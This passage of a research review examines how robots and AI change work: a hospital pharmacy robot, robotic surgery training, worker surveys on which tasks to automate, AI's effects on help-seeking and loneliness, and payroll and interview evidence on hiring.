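Wright's fieldwork is also old, done between 2016 and 2020, largely before the recent advances in AI. Better software might help a robot like Pepper hold a conversation, but it won't fix physical problems, such as Hug not fitting through a door.

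The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. A robot that creates work could lead a home to employ more people, which would look like good news in a count of staff. It is harder to see why such a robot would make staff easier to keep, so the finding that robots did so is the best reason to think that many homes had a better experience than Sakura did.

The surveys are consistent with one of Wright's predictions. He expects robots to make it easier to employ migrants who speak little Japanese, because a machine can lead the songs and do the lifting, and he expects care work to become less secure and less valued as a result. The surveys don't cover migrants, but they found that homes with robots relied more on part-time and less experienced staff.

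A useful next study would put observers in a dozen of the surveyed homes, some with bed sensors and some with lifting robots, and time how long staff spend with each resident.

### One dispensing robot, three groups of staff

Sakura could send its robots back, but two British hospital pharmacies kept theirs and spent years adjusting to them. The pharmacies were about 20 miles apart and had the same chief pharmacist. For *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations*, Barrett, Oborn and colleagues (2011) observed them for 20 days in total and held 41 interviews, including repeat interviews with some people.

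Three groups worked there. Pharmacists checked prescriptions. Technicians, with at least two years of college training, mostly labelled medicines and fetched them from the shelves, and they called the fetching "shopping". Assistants, who needed no training, kept the shelves full and took supplies to the wards. The groups worked side by side among the shelves and saw each other all day.

The robot was a closed cabinet that held about 10,000 boxes of medicine. An assistant scanned each box and fed it in at the back. When someone at the front ordered a medicine, a mechanical arm picked it out and sent it down a chute. The robot fully replaced people in most of the "shopping", or fetching of medicines. Dispensing became faster, with fewer errors overall, though the paper gives no figures. The effects differed between groups of workers.

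| | Skills | Status | Control over their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | Learned to reprogram the robot, and had more time for patients and research | Rose | Decided how the robot would work |
| Technicians | Learned to maintain, repair and later reprogram it | Rose; one became "difficult to replace" | Could jump the queue when busy |
| Assistants | Got no training in fixing it | Fell | Had to wait for the robot and for technicians |

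Pharmacists and technicians visited the robot's manufacturer together before the purchase and planned the installation for months, but nobody consulted the assistants. The pharmacists didn't feel threatened when technicians took on work with the robot, because they already wanted to spend less time dispensing.

The assistants' problems began because the robot's arm could handle only one box at a time. The pharmacists and technicians had the software programmed to serve waiting patients first, then the wards, and to load new stock last. This order was reasonable for a hospital, but it left the assistants, who used to unload a whole trolley at once, waiting beside it for much of the day. Some missed breaks or stayed late. The robot also stood in the middle of the room, which gave the front more space but left the assistants in a cramped area behind it.

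### Asking for help five times a day

When the arm jammed, only people with a password could open the cabinet. One assistant had to walk to the front and ask a technician for help. The technician nudged a box into place in about five seconds and left without showing her how. It was the fifth time that day. Another assistant said the passwords made her feel like "a second-class citizen".

The robot had strained the assistants' relationship with the technicians, even though the assistants asked them for help more often. Asking for help can be a sign of trust, but here the assistants asked because they had no choice. Someone watching can tell the difference, which a count of requests doesn't show.

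The pharmacies also dealt with the technicians' complaints faster than the assistants'. Large ward orders, sometimes for 40 of one item, kept the arm busy while patients waited at the front. A pharmacist changed the software to refuse any order for more than nine, which solved the technicians' problem by the next day. The assistants then had to pick the large orders from the shelves by hand.

Their own relief came more slowly:

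- One assistant started at 7 a.m. instead of 9, to load the robot before anyone else needed it.
- Several months after the first robot arrived, the manufacturer supplied a longer belt that held up to 60 boxes, so assistants could scan a batch and go and do something else.
- Nearly two years after it arrived, the pharmacy added a separate system for ward orders. A manager explained the delay: "We were happy to let it ride because it didn't affect me".

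Mechanical parts take longer to change than software, but a password and some training would have been quick to provide and would have removed most of the assistants' daily humiliation. There may be good reasons to limit who reaches into a machine with a moving arm, but the assistants could have been taught those reasons too.

With the new belt, the robot sometimes delivered the wrong medicine, an error it had not made before. Staff assumed that the robot couldn't be at fault, so technicians and pharmacists stood over the assistants as they loaded it. A manager later conceded that features of the system made accurate loading harder than it looked. Nobody had found the cause by the time the fieldwork ended. The assistants hated the supervision, which brought the groups into closer contact than before.

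The similar results at the two pharmacies are weaker evidence than similar results from independent sites would be, because the pharmacies shared a chief pharmacist and some staff, and passed software fixes to each other. Barrett and colleagues contrast their results with a 1986 study by Stephen Barley, in which the same kind of scanner affected two hospitals differently. So another hospital could buy the same robot and have happier assistants, particularly if it included them in the planning.

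### The surgeon in the corner

The da Vinci surgical robot closely fits the definition of assistive design, because the surgeon makes every decision and controls every movement of the instruments, with more precision than bare hands allow. But, as in the pharmacies, a machine that assists one person can change the work of everyone nearby.

For *Losing Touch*, Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman followed the use of the surgical robot for 25 months. Surgeons gained some abilities and lost others, including part of their sense of touch. They also moved away from the operating table. Fadden's *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change* describes the surgeon sitting at a console in a corner, looking into a screen, while the robot stands over the patient.

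The rest of the team changed positions and duties. Residents (trainee surgeons) moved towards the console to see what the surgeon was doing. Nurses moved into the space this left beside the patient and took on surgical tasks that required new skills. The anaesthetist became responsible for the safety of the whole patient and had to plan for emergencies. In time, the robotic surgical nurse emerged as a new specialism.

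Faraj says good surgical teams coordinate largely by reading each other, so people know what comes next without being told. A surgeon looking into a console can't see a nurse hesitate, so teams had to find other ways to pass on what the surgeon could no longer see or feel. Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019), in *Sensing (Co)operations*, watched the same robot in two teaching hospitals and also found teams adjusting to the change in what they could see and touch. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one team, although neither study shows whether operations became safer.

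Someone also has to look after the machine. In *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) studied a different surgical robot, Mako, whose manufacturer requires one of its own specialists on the operating team. They argue that people who think only of a surgeon and a robot overlook this work. Pharmacy technicians who did similar work got training and a better job, but at Sakura it was added to care workers' already full days without either benefit.

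### Trainees with little to do

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) compares how residents learn open and robotic surgery, drawing on two years of research that included observation at five sites and interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Residents learned open surgery as they always had, by doing a little more of each operation as they improved, but in robotic surgery the surgeon could do nearly everything alone.

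A resident who got a turn at the robot could lose it immediately. One told Beane that when the surgeon takes back control, you sit there thinking about your mistake "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap" (Beane, Medical Xpress, 2018). In open surgery, the resident would still have been working at that point.

Beane told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot. A resident who would have operated for two hours in an open procedure would get 6 to 12 minutes. American hospitals did over 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 per cent more than in 2012.

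Most residents never learned robotic surgery well, whereas the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have lost part of a skill they already had. All the residents could still legally perform robotic surgery once they finished training. The harm appears late, and the hospital that saves time by letting the surgeon work alone may not be the one that later employs the resident.

The few who did learn bent the rules, a practice Beane calls "shadow learning". In a talk transcribed on Amara, he says they specialised in robotic surgery as early as medical school, and their general education suffered. They spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings of operations. They found ways to operate on patients with little expert supervision.

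These methods are poor models for a training programme. Unsupervised practice puts patients at risk, and a hospital that quietly tolerates it can't check how well it works. It is also unclear how much the methods helped, because residents ambitious enough to spend hundreds of extra hours on simulators might have learned more than their classmates under any system. A hospital could separate the effect of practice from that of ambition by giving extra simulator time to residents chosen at random. Finding out whether patients of poorly trained surgeons fared worse would take records of complications from many hospitals.

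Beane has proposed a more open version of some of this. In IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he describes a shared library of surgical videos, which he was starting to build with a colleague, Juho Kim. Surgeons would annotate the recordings and could disagree about the best technique. He also mentions virtual reality programs that let trainees practise whole procedures.

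Both would give residents more exposure to surgery without slowing down any operations, but neither gives them a surgeon who watches their hands and lets them continue after a small mistake. To provide that, a hospital would have to reserve parts of real operations for residents, at the console or beside the patient. Operations would take longer if residents worked at the console. If they worked beside the patient, they would be taking back tasks that nurses have only recently learned, and some nurses might object.

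## Surveys and scenario studies: which tasks and contacts workers want to keep

Nobody consulted the pharmacy assistants about their robot. Surveys are a cheap way to ask workers what they want from a machine before it arrives. Researchers have recently asked several thousand workers which tasks they would give to AI, and have used imaginary scenarios to test whether AI changes how people deal with colleagues. Nearly all the participants worked at computers, so the results apply to a care worker's notes but hardly at all to lifting or washing.

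### The tasks that mean most to workers

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves, and the researchers kept 171 that at least three participants knew very well. Workers answered 33 questions about each task on a scale from 1 to 5, including questions about pointless paperwork and about whether the task needed new ideas, left the worker free to decide how to do it, or went better face to face.

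The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, answer the same questions for 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. They used an index built from patents to compare tasks that AI is likely to affect with those it isn't likely to affect.

Seven of the 33 questions separated tasks within AI's reach from tasks outside it. Tasks within its reach, such as an art director sketching a basic layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Tasks outside its reach, such as a counsellor helping a student whose academic and personal troubles overlap, scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection.

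Ranjit and colleagues argue that AI's main risk is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, but their data support a weaker claim. The result for creativity disappears when they use only the human ratings, though the other six hold up. They also counted a difference of 0.1 points as meaningful, so some of the gaps may matter little to anyone doing the job. A patent shows what AI might do, whether it replaces the worker or assists. An art director choosing among ten AI layouts could enjoy the work either more or less.

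### The tasks workers would hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Participants described their work aloud, considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether losing it might threaten their job, and then rated how much they wanted AI to do it entirely for them.

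For 46.1 per cent of tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. The most common reason, given in 69 per cent of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks scored above the midpoint. Several people in these fields wanted help with the tedious parts of a project but not with the creative work.

Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose loss might put them out of work (−0.22). Their wishes correlated only weakly (0.17) with 52 AI experts' ratings of how well AI could perform each task. An employer who automates whatever AI does best is therefore almost as likely to take away tasks workers want to keep as tasks they would be glad to lose.

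Start-ups don't seem to follow workers' wishes either. Shao and colleagues matched tasks to companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, and 41 per cent of the matches involved tasks that workers did not want automated, which they call a critical mismatch. But the number of companies per task was about the same whether workers wanted automation or not, so the start-ups were ignoring workers' wishes rather than opposing them.

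### How involved workers want to be

The Stanford team also measured how much a person should stay involved in each task, using a five-level Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI does the task alone |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | AI needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | AI cannot work without continuous human involvement |

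In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. H3 is defined as synergy, which laboratory experiments on average have not found. However, workers saw it on the form as "Moderate Collaboration Needed", so they may not have had synergy in mind.

Workers chose a higher level of involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level on 26.9 per cent, and a lower level on the remaining quarter. Shao and colleagues interpret the first figure as a preference for more involvement, and expect friction as AI improves.

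But workers were rating how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively, which depends partly on how good AI is. A worker who chose H4 might have wanted to stay involved, or might have expected the AI to do the job badly. Among workers who expressed worries about AI in the spoken interviews, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or reliability, and 16 per cent mentioned its lack of human qualities. If distrust explains most of the gap, the gap should shrink as workers see better AI. If people want to stay involved for other reasons, it will remain, and employers will meet resistance. In early 2025, the experts already thought that AI alone could do most of the tasks in 16 occupations, including computer programming.

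Workers' answers are easier to interpret at the top of the scale, H5, where the tasks stood out for how much communication with other people they involve. This fits the findings of Ranjit and colleagues and the objections of the care workers at Sakura, who did not want a machine to come between them and the residents. Neither survey asked patients, pupils or customers which tasks they would want a person to do.

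### What developers build and what workers ask for

A tool can assist with the right task and still be irritating to use. Ranjit and colleagues asked workers, and 197 people in software, data and other technical jobs, what an AI system for each task should be like. They answered on five-point scales with a different trait at each end. The table shows the largest disagreements, averaged over those of the 19 economic sectors where the gap was clear.

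| Workers prefer | Developers aim for | Average gap in points | Sectors with a clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 1.6 | 16 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 0.9 | 5 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 0.8 | 2 |
| Flexible | Determined | 0.7 | 9 |

The gap over politeness was widest in production, engineering and science. An engineer who asks about a fault wants a short checklist but gets several polite paragraphs. In education and social work, the disagreement was more about strictness, because these jobs are full of exceptions, such as a student who hands in work late for a good reason. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the user and is open to challenge. Openness to challenge matters most for assistive design, because workers can't really make decisions if the tool doesn't let them question it.

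These figures also come from GPT-4o imitating the two groups, but the human ratings gave almost the same result for politeness, which had the largest gap. It is less certain that the developers represent the industry, because the researchers recruited them through an online survey platform and perhaps few of them build the products that other people use at work.

Ranjit and colleagues suggest ways to keep the enjoyable parts of a task with the worker. A writing tool could prompt the worker for two or three main ideas before it drafts anything, or let the worker tick a box marked "I want to do this part myself". They did not test either design. For tasks that depend on relationships, they suggest that AI prepare a summary beforehand and stay silent during the conversation, roughly as an ambient scribe does in a consultation.

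### Asking a colleague after using AI

Even a tool that leaves the worker in charge of a task can remove a reason to talk to a colleague. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reduces *help-seeking*, which means asking colleagues for help, information or feedback.

The participants were 248 American office workers who used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Each read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day, eight with AI and two without. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback, and how comfortable they would feel involving the colleague at all. This produced 2,444 sets of ratings.

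The AI scenarios varied in the kind of task, whether the AI helped with the task or did it, whether it could draw on the company's documents, and whether colleagues could see the conversation with it. The table shows how much lower help-seeking was with AI than without it.

| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on a draft | −0.26 |
| Checking that one's own view makes sense | −0.17 (could be chance) |
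| Looking up information | −0.12 (could be chance) |
| All four | −0.24 |

The sense of connection to the colleague fell by 0.25. In the researchers' pilot data, ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.73 points after allowing for differences between people. By that measure the effects are modest. The average drop in help-seeking is about a third of a standard deviation, and the drop for brainstorming is more than half. Help-seeking was lowest for information searches among the four tasks, but it averaged 3.62 out of 5 there, so most people still meant to ask.

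One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less". Another expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. Collaboration may decline most in brainstorming because it is hard to tell when a list of ideas is good enough, and an AI's list looks finished. That would be worrying because, in the Procter & Gamble experiment, pairs without AI were better at picking their best idea than people with AI.

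It made no detectable difference whether the AI helped with the task or did it. The estimated gap was 0.04 points, and the data rule out a gap much larger than 0.1. An assistive design chosen to protect a worker's judgment may therefore not protect contact among colleagues. In the nursing home, a care worker who discusses a difficult resident with the software might be as unlikely to ask the previous shift as one who lets the software write the whole care plan.

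Chow and colleagues also report that managers' relationships were less vulnerable than other people's. In the AI scenarios, junior staff scored 0.50 points below managers on help-seeking, and senior staff who weren't managers scored 0.41 below. But only 21 participants were managers, and the comparison leaves out the scenarios without AI, so managers may be more willing to ask for help whatever tools they use. To show that AI affects managers less, the researchers would have to compare how far each group's scores fell between the scenarios without AI and those with it.

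### Letting the team see the AI

Visibility to colleagues made the largest difference of any feature of the AI. Help-seeking was 0.31 points lower and connection 0.34 points lower when participants imagined using the AI privately than when colleagues could see the conversation.

Half the AI scenarios described private use and half visible use, so the two should lie about equally far on either side of the average drop of 0.24 points. This puts private use roughly 0.39 points below working without AI and visible use about 0.09 below. Most of the loss in the experiment therefore came from private use, which is how most people now use AI at work.

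Participants gave practical reasons. A colleague who can see the conversation already knows the background, so participants could ask "without me having to explain it from scratch". The colleague can also see that the person asking has tried to solve the problem alone, and nobody has to admit to using AI.

Visible AI use also has drawbacks, including extra work for coworkers. Someone who gets tagged at the end of a long exchange has to read it and work out what the question is before answering. Chow and colleagues suggest that the AI could summarise the exchange and help the worker write a short, clear request.

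The person asking may also be judged badly. Chow and colleagues cite studies in which people saw colleagues who used AI, or admitted to it, as lazier, less competent or less trustworthy. Their own participants had less to fear than most, because they were comfortable with AI and over 70 per cent worked for organisations that encouraged it. In a firm where people hide their use of AI, a shared workspace might lead them to use it less, or to use a private AI tool at home. People might also feel differently about sharing their use of AI if a manager were reading.

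### Does AI make people lonely?

Colleagues get to know each other partly by asking for help, so people might become lonelier if they stop asking. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies of loneliness among people who work with AI, and also examines whether they help colleagues more. The paper's theory is that people respond to an AI system somewhat as they would to a coworker, and then miss the signals, such as a smile, that tell them they belong.

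In the first study, engineers reported how often they used AI and, a week later, how lonely they felt. The other three studies randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. The table gives the increase in loneliness in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's figures. It also gives the correlation between AI use and helping colleagues, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

| Participants | Method | Increase in loneliness | Correlation with helping |
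|---|---|---|---|
| 166 engineers, Taiwan | Survey | 0.2 for each standard deviation of extra AI use | 0.10 |
| 120 property consultants, Indonesia | Three days at work | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 214 workers, United States | Online business game, about half an hour | 0.4 | −0.06 |
| 294 technology company staff, Malaysia | Three days at work | 0.5 | −0.08 |

Loneliness was higher with AI in all four studies, but the studies are not equally trustworthy. In the American study, people in the AI group were on average more than seven years older than the others, and their comfort with closeness, reported before the game began, was also sharply different. Random assignment almost never produces such large gaps between groups of this size, so something may have gone wrong. The Indonesian groups were also unbalanced, though less so, and an effect of 1.2 standard deviations after three days is suspiciously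 large.

The Malaysian study is the best evidence because its groups were well matched. The AI group felt lonelier even though they reported as much contact with coworkers as the other group. This supports the theory over the simpler explanation that AI replaces conversations. Loneliness increased by 1.12 points among people who worried a lot about rejection or being left alone, and by 0.27 points, which could be chance, among those who worried little.

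However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who had just spent three days under instructions to use AI as much as possible may have guessed the purpose of a question about loneliness. The AI did jobs such as financial forecasting and was very different from today's chatbots, which can be warm and chatty. Whether that warmth makes loneliness better or worse is a separate question.

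### The claim about helping

The paper's abstract also says that working with AI may lead people to help their colleagues more. This is an *indirect effect*, which the researchers calculate by multiplying two links together. In Malaysia, AI raised people's wish for company by 1.47 points, and each extra point of that wish went with 0.10 more points of helping, as rated by a coworker:

1.47 × 0.10 ≈ 0.15

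But coworkers rated the AI group's helping about 0.16 points lower overall, a difference that could be due to chance. If the wish for company did raise the ratings by 0.15, something else lowered them by about twice as much. Loneliness may be the cause, since lonelier people helped less. The link between the wish for company and helping is also only a correlation, because nobody assigned the wish for company at random.

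The same applies to the paper's more alarming results about drinking and insomnia. Lonelier people in Malaysia drank more and slept worse, but the AI group as a whole did not. A manager who read only the abstract might expect AI to make staff more helpful and less healthy, but the best of the four studies shows neither effect.

### Why a survey cannot settle the question

In the largest recent survey on loneliness and AI, Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury questioned 1,545 American office workers. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* reports that about 74 per cent used AI for personal or social support, including career advice (64 per cent), friendship and enjoyment (50 per cent) and emotional support (35 per cent). Only 12 per cent said AI had made them less lonely.

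In the CHRO Association's *Keeping the Human Connection in the Workplace in an AI World*, about half the participants were lonely at work, with 16 per cent scoring high on the loneliness scale and 36 per cent medium. All the participants used AI, so without a comparison group of non-users, the survey can't show whether AI affected their loneliness. Hadley says the data do not indicate that talking with AI makes people lonelier in general.

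It would still be hard to tell from a survey that included non-users whether AI makes workers lonely. Suppose AI has no effect on loneliness, and a firm has 100 lonely workers and 100 who aren't lonely. Lonely people turn to AI for company, so 60 of them use it heavily, compared with 40 of the others. The survey would then show that 60 per cent of heavy users are lonely, compared with 40 per cent of light users. If AI had caused the whole gap of 20 percentage points, the survey would show the same numbers.

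Something else, such as working from home, could also cause both AI use and loneliness. People who work from home see less of their colleagues and may find a chatbot easier to reach than a person. The Taiwanese study asked about AI use first and loneliness a week later, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people who were lonely in the second week were probably lonely in the first.

Hadley and Wright found that lonely staff were more pessimistic about AI and more likely to fear that it would worsen or replace their jobs. If this puts lonely people off using AI, the bias would be in the opposite direction, and a survey could find no link between AI use and loneliness even where AI does harm.

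### When fewer questions are welcome

Asking colleagues for help also takes up their time, and such requests can wear people out, which management researchers call "collaborative overload". Chow and colleagues accept that AI could relieve it by answering routine questions. They also cite a survey of service staff in China by Yu and co-authors, in which those who worked more with AI asked for less help because they felt better able to cope.

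Suppose a new care worker asks an experienced colleague ten questions a shift, eight of them about where things are or how to fill in a form. If software answers those eight, the colleague saves some time and may give the other two more attention. But the newcomer may be willing to ask the two hard questions only because they got to know the colleague by asking the easy ones.

The scenario experiment gives the optimistic view some support, but help-seeking fell least for looking up information, the kind of question overloaded colleagues would most like to avoid. This may be because people already try not to bother others with such questions. Help-seeking fell most for brainstorming, where a colleague has more to offer. AI may therefore relieve colleagues less than its advocates expect, and replace more of the conversations worth having.

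An employer could try to influence this. Hadley suggests setting up AI tools to sometimes refer people to a colleague instead of answering, and spending some of the time saved on shared meals or outings. In the nursing home, the software could tell the newcomer where the spare sheets are. If the newcomer asked how to calm a particular resident, it could name the care worker who knows her best. Only 33 per cent of the people in Hadley and Wright's survey had received any guidance from their leaders on how AI might affect their working relationships.

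### Intentions and behaviour

Most of these findings concern what people say they want or would do, which can differ from what they do. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records of how people used the chatbot Claude around the start of 2025. The ten occupations keenest on automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use. Some of these occupations may employ few people, or their employers may not provide AI, but the figure shows that stated wishes predict little about use.

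In the scenarios, asking a colleague had no drawbacks. At work, it can mean waiting for a reply or looking incompetent. Asking AI involves neither, so the real drop in help-seeking could be larger than 0.24 points. The drop could also be smaller, because habits and regular meetings keep people in touch whatever they intend, and meetings barely changed in the trial of Microsoft's office assistant.

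The coworkers' ratings in Malaysia come closer to measuring behaviour, but they cover three days and describe giving help, not asking for it. A researcher who counted requests for help in real teams would also have to find out why people made them, since some workers, like the pharmacy assistants, ask only because they have no choice.

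## Company practice: whether employers use AI to assist or to replace

Employers usually buy the AI tools and decide how many people to hire, though workers may know which tasks they want to keep. Evidence about employers' choices comes from AI usage logs, payrolls, and interviews with managers and staff. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and earns money when firms use them.

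### Handing over a task or working on it together

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on samples of Claude conversations, which software sorts by how the user and Claude divide the work. The June edition defines *automation* as the user asking Claude to complete a task with little or no input (Anthropic, 2026). The user may give a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or only ask for adjustments, such as making an email more casual. *Augmentation* covers conversations in which the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback from it. The label describes a style of conversation and doesn't measure whether the person did better work.

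Anthropic reports separately on Claude's use in chat and through its programming interface, which lets a firm's software send requests to Claude directly.

| Data | Chat | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 report | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% augmentation, 45% automation | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Less automation than before |

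The November chat figures come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, and the February ones from PPC Land, a trade publication. PPC Land reports a sharp fall in automation on the programming interface but attributes it to a shift in how workflows are classified, so firms may not have changed what they do.

The 77 per cent partly reflects how the interface works, so it isn't clear evidence that businesses prefer replacement. When software sends the request, there is usually nobody present to collaborate with Claude. Suppose a nursing home's software sends a night's sensor readings to Claude and shows the care worker a suggested order of visits. The request would probably count as automation, although the care worker still decides which room to visit first.

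The problem with the chat figure is that it includes personal conversations, which make up about 35 per cent of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

People also delegate more when the product makes it easy. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can work for long periods without supervision. When Anthropic compared articles and blog posts written with Claude Code and with its chat products, the median chat conversation took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session contained one human instruction. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and a gap remained when both products ran the same model. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code, but an employer that buys one product instead of the other is probably also choosing how much its staff will delegate. Delegation could therefore be growing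 elsewhere even if the share of collaboration in chat stays steady.

### When a collaborative chat replaces somebody else

The Index records how a person works with Claude, so it can't show who used to do the task. A care worker's conversation with Claude to improve a resident's care plan would count as augmentation even if a senior nurse used to write the plans and the home no longer pays for the nurse's time.

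AI that assists one person can replace the work of another, and this seems to be common. Anthropic linked the conversations of about 9,700 users to a survey, and 27 per cent of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. An executive who works through a query with Claude is collaborating with it, even though the company no longer hires an analyst to do that work.

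A collaborative conversation with AI can also produce a tool that automates the task from then on. Staff at the companies Anthropic interviewed in 2026 had built many small programs with AI. Of the about 100 that researchers could categorise, 80 per cent automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*).

The opposite error is also possible. A nurse who asks Claude to translate a leaflet for a patient is automating the translation, and may talk to the patient more as a result.

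### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show whether people are losing work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do and divided them into five groups.

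| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

The study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The trouble is concentrated among the young. If their employment in exposed occupations had kept pace with that in other occupations, it would have grown by 10 per cent instead of falling by 11:

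0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19 per cent. By the same measure it was 15 per cent in data up to July 2025. (Earlier editions gave 13 and then 16 per cent, but these came from a different calculation, so comparing them with 19 would exaggerate the growth.)

The 19 per cent shortfall measures the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who are out of work. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall cuts those 57 jobs to 51, and a 10 per cent rise takes the other 43 to 47, so the total falls only from 100 to 98. Some young people may have taken a less exposed job instead, which widens the gap by both shrinking the more exposed group and enlarging the other.

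Employers mostly did this by hiring less. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in others. By contrast, over a third of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60 per cent. So far, the larger risk for young people has been not getting hired.

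### Automating and complementary uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Economic Index to examine whether the kind of AI use matters. For each occupation, they calculated the shares of related Claude use that were automation and augmentation (which they call complementary use).

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation of extra automation, and the effect shrank with age. Complementary use was not linked to slower growth, and among workers in their forties each standard deviation of it was linked to about 2.4 points more growth. The three economists call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI affects jobs. They suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings, but complements knowledge gained through practice.

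The contrast supports the case for assistive design and is hard to explain without AI. But it depends on the Index's labels, which have the problems described above. It also compares occupations that differ in many ways besides how people use Claude. Occupations where people readily hand tasks over may always have had more routine work for juniors, and that work could be shrinking for several reasons.

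The result also doesn't show that an assistive tool protects a firm's newcomers. A senior programmer who used to give small jobs to a junior may now give them to an AI agent. The tool assists the senior programmer, who still makes all the decisions, but the firm may stop hiring juniors. Even a tool that helps newcomers most, like the one in the customer-support study, can lead a firm to hire fewer of them if workers need fewer hours to solve the same number of problems.

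### Other explanations for the gap

Several things besides AI changed after 2022. Interest rates rose, which hurt firms that borrow to expand. Working from home made some jobs easier to move abroad and may have made juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for these one at a time. The table compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25.

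| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (could be chance) |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Education is a more serious alternative explanation, because accounting for it halves the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so if the market for young graduates weakened for some other reason, the weakening would look like an effect of AI in the study.

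But if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, it will hit graduate jobs hardest, and adjusting for education will remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The economists also found a similar gap among occupations that don't require a degree, which favours AI as the explanation. The payroll data can't show how much of the halving is an overcorrection.

Another reason for doubt is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, although the gap was back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. AI probably accounts for some of the missing hires, but nobody can yet say whether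 it accounts for most of them.

### What 58 companies said

Interviews can reveal why a firm hired fewer people, which payrolls can't. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, researchers held 66 interviews with people at 58 American companies that use Claude, including start-ups, law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. They found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The fullest set of figures is in a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), and Neely adds the number that hired more:

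- About two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI.
- Ten hired more, mainly to introduce the tools.
- Nine cut back on contractors. One financial firm dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors.
- Five got rid of employees who firmly resisted AI.
- Two eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off.

Most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

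Few American employees were laid off because AI took over their jobs. More companies removed people for resisting AI than because AI had replaced them. Workers who fear dismissal for resisting AI may hesitate to reject its advice.

Anthropic interviewed only companies that were paying for its product, so firms that had tried AI and given it up were missing. Managers may also find it easier to tell a supplier about a vacancy they didn't fill than about a person they dismissed. The researchers chose companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American business as a whole. Still, the interviews were anonymous, the finding about hiring agrees with the payroll study, and some of the other results reflect badly on the product.

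### Who gets the time that AI saves

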